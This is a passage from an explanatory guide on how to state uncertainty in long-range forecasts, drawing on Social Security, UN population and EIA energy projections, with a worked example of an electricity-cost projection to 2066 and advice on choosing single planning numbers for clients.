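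The fullest statement of limits is in the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). The trustees publish low-cost and high-cost cases but say that these "do not provide an indication of the probability" that the outcome will lie between them. To estimate probabilities, they run 5,000 simulations in which birth rates, immigration, wages and other quantities vary at random. In 95% of the simulations, the combined trust funds run out between 2032 and 2039. The trustees warn that "the true range of uncertainty might be larger than indicated", because the model reflects only what happened in the historical period and does not randomly vary some quantities, such as retirement and marriage rates.

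The median date, 2034, is only eight years away, so that range of dates is not evidence of skill over 75 years. The projected date has also been fairly steady, staying between 2033 and 2035 in the last 15 annual reports and between 2029 and 2042 in the last 36 (Social Security Administration, 2026).

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) shows Social Security's 75-year deficit rising from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable payroll in a single year. In *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, Munnell (2026) welcomes the trustees' overdue recognition that fertility will not rebound and that lower immigration will reduce revenue. She finds their new assumptions on productivity and mortality unpersuasive, and thinks they hide part of the damage. The trustees centre their simulations on their main assumptions, so the whole range of results shifts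 when those assumptions change.

| | EIA | UN Population Division | Social Security Trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year covered | 2050 | 2100 | 2100 |
| Central figure | A baseline that EIA says is not the most likely case | A medium scenario based on the middle of the simulations | A "best estimate" |
| Alternative cases | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Ranges with a probability | None | 80% and 95% | 80% and 95% |
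| Main gap | Nothing to tell readers which cases are likelier | No range in the short summary; uncertainty about the starting point | Changes unlike those in the historical data |

### The parts of a good statement

None of the three bodies covers everything. A statement about the 2060s should contain eight things:

1. *The kind of claim.* The reader should know whether the figure is a forecast, a projection or part of a scenario. Some figures are mixtures. The trustees give their best estimate of births and wages but assume that Congress leaves the law alone, so the result is a projection.
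2. *The few assumptions that matter most.* Craig and colleagues warn that deeply buried assumptions can drive the main results of a very detailed forecast, and a 200-page appendix does little to reveal them. The UN Population Division names an important one, that fertility will recover slightly in many countries where it is now low. A reader who shares Munnell's doubts about such a recovery in the United States can at least tell that similar doubts elsewhere would lower the world total.
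3. *A range, its probability and its source.* The source may be past errors, simulations or somebody's judgement. Elder and colleagues point out that some of the most influential uncertainties may not fit into a model at all, so the author has to name them in words.
4. *The last year with a central number.* Beyond that year the author gives only ranges, directions and probabilities. One reasonable rule is to stop when the outcome is more likely than not to miss the central figure by more than a factor of two. World population may never reach that point this century, but the cost of a technology can reach it within a few decades.
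5. *Which conclusions are robust and which are scenario-bound.* In all of EIA's cases, coal use declines and transport uses less energy in 2050 than in 2025. But electric vehicles make up 40% to 46% of cars and other light vehicles on American roads in 2050 only if the 2024 emission standards survive. Without them the share is about 18%.
6. *What would overturn the conclusions.* This should be something people can observe long before the 2060s, with a date and a threshold.
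7. *The date of the next revision.* EIA prints "2027" at the top of the outlook, next to the release date. A reader who finds the document in 2031 will know to look for a newer one.
8. *Wording that somebody could score later.* EIA's phrase "relatively flat", for total energy use to 2050, leaves room for argument. Its figures for most cases, from a fall of 0.6% a year to no growth, do not.

### One sentence, rewritten

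Suppose an analyst drafts the sentence "Electricity from this source will cost $10 per megawatt-hour in 2066," when it costs $30 today. Lafond and colleagues note that people who forecast costs from experience curves typically publish single figures like this and neglect the uncertainty.

The analyst got $10 by extending a 30-year record in which the cost fell by about 2.7% a year. The random-walk formula, with yearly shocks of about 15%, gives a standard error of 1.45 in the logarithm of the cost after 40 years. The 95% range is therefore

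10 ÷ *e*^(1.96 × 1.45) to 10 × *e*^(1.96 × 1.45), or about $0.60 to $170

The top of the range is nearly 300 times the bottom. There is about a 3% chance that the cost will round to $10, and only a 37% chance that it will be between $5 and $20. The draft therefore gives almost no information about the price in 2066.

However, the same model is useful for forecasting whether the cost will fall. Today's cost is three times the central figure, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, or 0.76 standard errors. A normal distribution has about 78% of its probability below that point, so the model gives a 78% chance that this electricity will be cheaper in 2066 than it is now.

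The 78% depends on the model. With the stronger autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs, the chance falls to 71%. If the downward trend has already ended and the cost now only fluctuates, the chance is 50%. The record can't rule this out, because a trend of 2.7% a year estimated from 30 years of such noisy data has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

The rule about a factor of two fixes the last year for a central number. In this model, the chance of being within a factor of two falls below half after about 25 years, which is 2051. The analyst could then write:

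> This is a projection of the average cost of electricity from plants that open in this country in 2066, in 2026 dollars. It assumes that costs will keep changing as they did from 1996 to 2026. On that assumption, there is about a 78% chance that the cost will be below today's $30 per megawatt-hour, and a 95% chance that it will be between $0.60 and $170. These figures are based on the size of past fluctuations and do not allow for a lasting break in the trend. A fall is more likely than a rise in both versions of the model we ran, but we cannot tell from either how large the fall would be. We give no central figure after 2051. For 2036, our central figure is $23, with an 80% range of $11 to $46. If the cost that year is above $46, we will stop relying on the past trend. We will revise this projection in 2031. Readers can check it against the energy ministry's annual cost survey.

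The figures for 2036 let people check the model within ten years. An outcome above $46 has a 10% chance even if the model is right, so it would be a warning sign but wouldn't refute the model. The analyst should also say what happens to the claim if nobody opens such a plant in 2066, which is quite possible if another source has become cheaper.

The 78% applies only if costs keep behaving as they have, so a forecast must also account for the chance that they won't. If the analyst thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a lasting break, after which costs are equally likely to rise or fall, the forecast is ⅔ × 78% + ⅓ × 50%, or about 69%. The analyst should state that the one-in-three chance is a judgement.

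The full paragraph is too long for a slide, so the analyst should also write a short version rather than leave that to a journalist: "If past trends continue, this electricity will probably be cheaper in 2066 than today (about a 78% chance), but nobody can say by how much."

### Common faults and how to repair them

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals that imply precision | "Demand in 2060 will be 151.3 terawatt-hours" | Write "about 150" and leave the decimals in the data file |
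| A high and a low case presented as the limits of the possible | "Demand will be between 110 and 200" | State the probability that the outcome will fall between them, or say that nobody has estimated it |
| One general disclaimer | A note on page 2 that the figures are not predictions, followed by 80 pages of "will" | Put the condition in the same sentence as the number |
| A reference case drawn in bold | One thick line among ten thin grey ones | Draw every case alike, or shade a range and leave out the central line |
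| A range that disappears from the summary | "World population will be 10.2 billion in 2100" | Put the range in the summary, the chart title and the press release |

Unnecessary decimals are the easiest fault to find in a long-range forecast. The Social Security Trustees put the program's cost in 2100 at 20.02% of taxable payroll in their main case, while the median of their simulations is 20.51%. A digit that two reasonable methods disagree about doesn't belong in the text. The trustees have a reason to keep some decimals, since they compare each year's figures with the last, but one decimal place would have been enough to show this year's change, from 3.8% to 4.4%.

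Outcomes can fall outside even the cases designed to be pessimistic or optimistic. The trustees set every important assumption in the costly direction at once in their high-cost case, which should make it extreme. Yet for two of the six measures they compare, the simulated 95% range extends beyond the low-cost or high-cost case.

EIA's outlook shows why a single disclaimer is not enough. EIA states in the introduction that the results are not predictions, but a later heading reads "Technology drives efficient consumption of energy through 2050". A reader who opens the document at that page sees an unqualified claim about the future.

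A bold line for the reference case is harder to give up, because analysts need a baseline. EIA describes its own as an experimental control, and controls are naturally used to measure differences. In the case without the 2024 vehicle standards, for example, Americans use 3 million more barrels of liquid fuel a day in 2050 than in the baseline. A chart of that difference shows the effect of the policy without suggesting that the baseline is what will happen. The difference may also be more reliable than either total, since some errors, such as a wrong population figure, affect both cases in much the same way.

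### When the client wants one number

Many decisions need a single number, so clients often object that they can't put a range into a budget or a cable order. The right number depends on the decision, and it is often not the central forecast.

In the example for 2066, the median, the most likely value and the average could each be considered the best single number. The median is $10. The most likely value is about $1.20, because the distribution is so lopsided. The average is about $29, nearly the same as today's cost, because a small chance of very high costs pulls it up. An analyst who gives a client "$10" has chosen the median without saying so.

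Suppose a supplier offers the client a contract that fixes the price in 2066 at $20. This is more than the forecast's median price but less than its average, so the contract looks like a good deal only when compared with the average. That average includes futures in which the client pays $170 or more without looking for an alternative. If the client could always buy from another source at $30, the average price it would pay without the contract falls to about $14, and the contract is a bad deal. Before supplying a number, the analyst therefore has to ask what else the client could do.

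The cable order works similarly. Suppose each terawatt-hour of missing capacity in 2060 would cost the invented country's grid company four times as much as each terawatt-hour of unused capacity. The company should then add capacity until the chance of needing more falls to one in five. That point is about 185 terawatt-hours with the plain random-walk range of 90 to 250, and about 200 with the wider range of 75 to 295. The central forecast is 150 in both cases, and a company that built for 150 would have a one in two chance of having too little capacity.

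The analyst can give the company a single number and label it: "Build for 200 terawatt-hours. This is a planning figure that allows for the high cost of a shortage, and we expect demand to be lower." If the finance department later wants to estimate revenue from the same cable, it should ask for a different figure.
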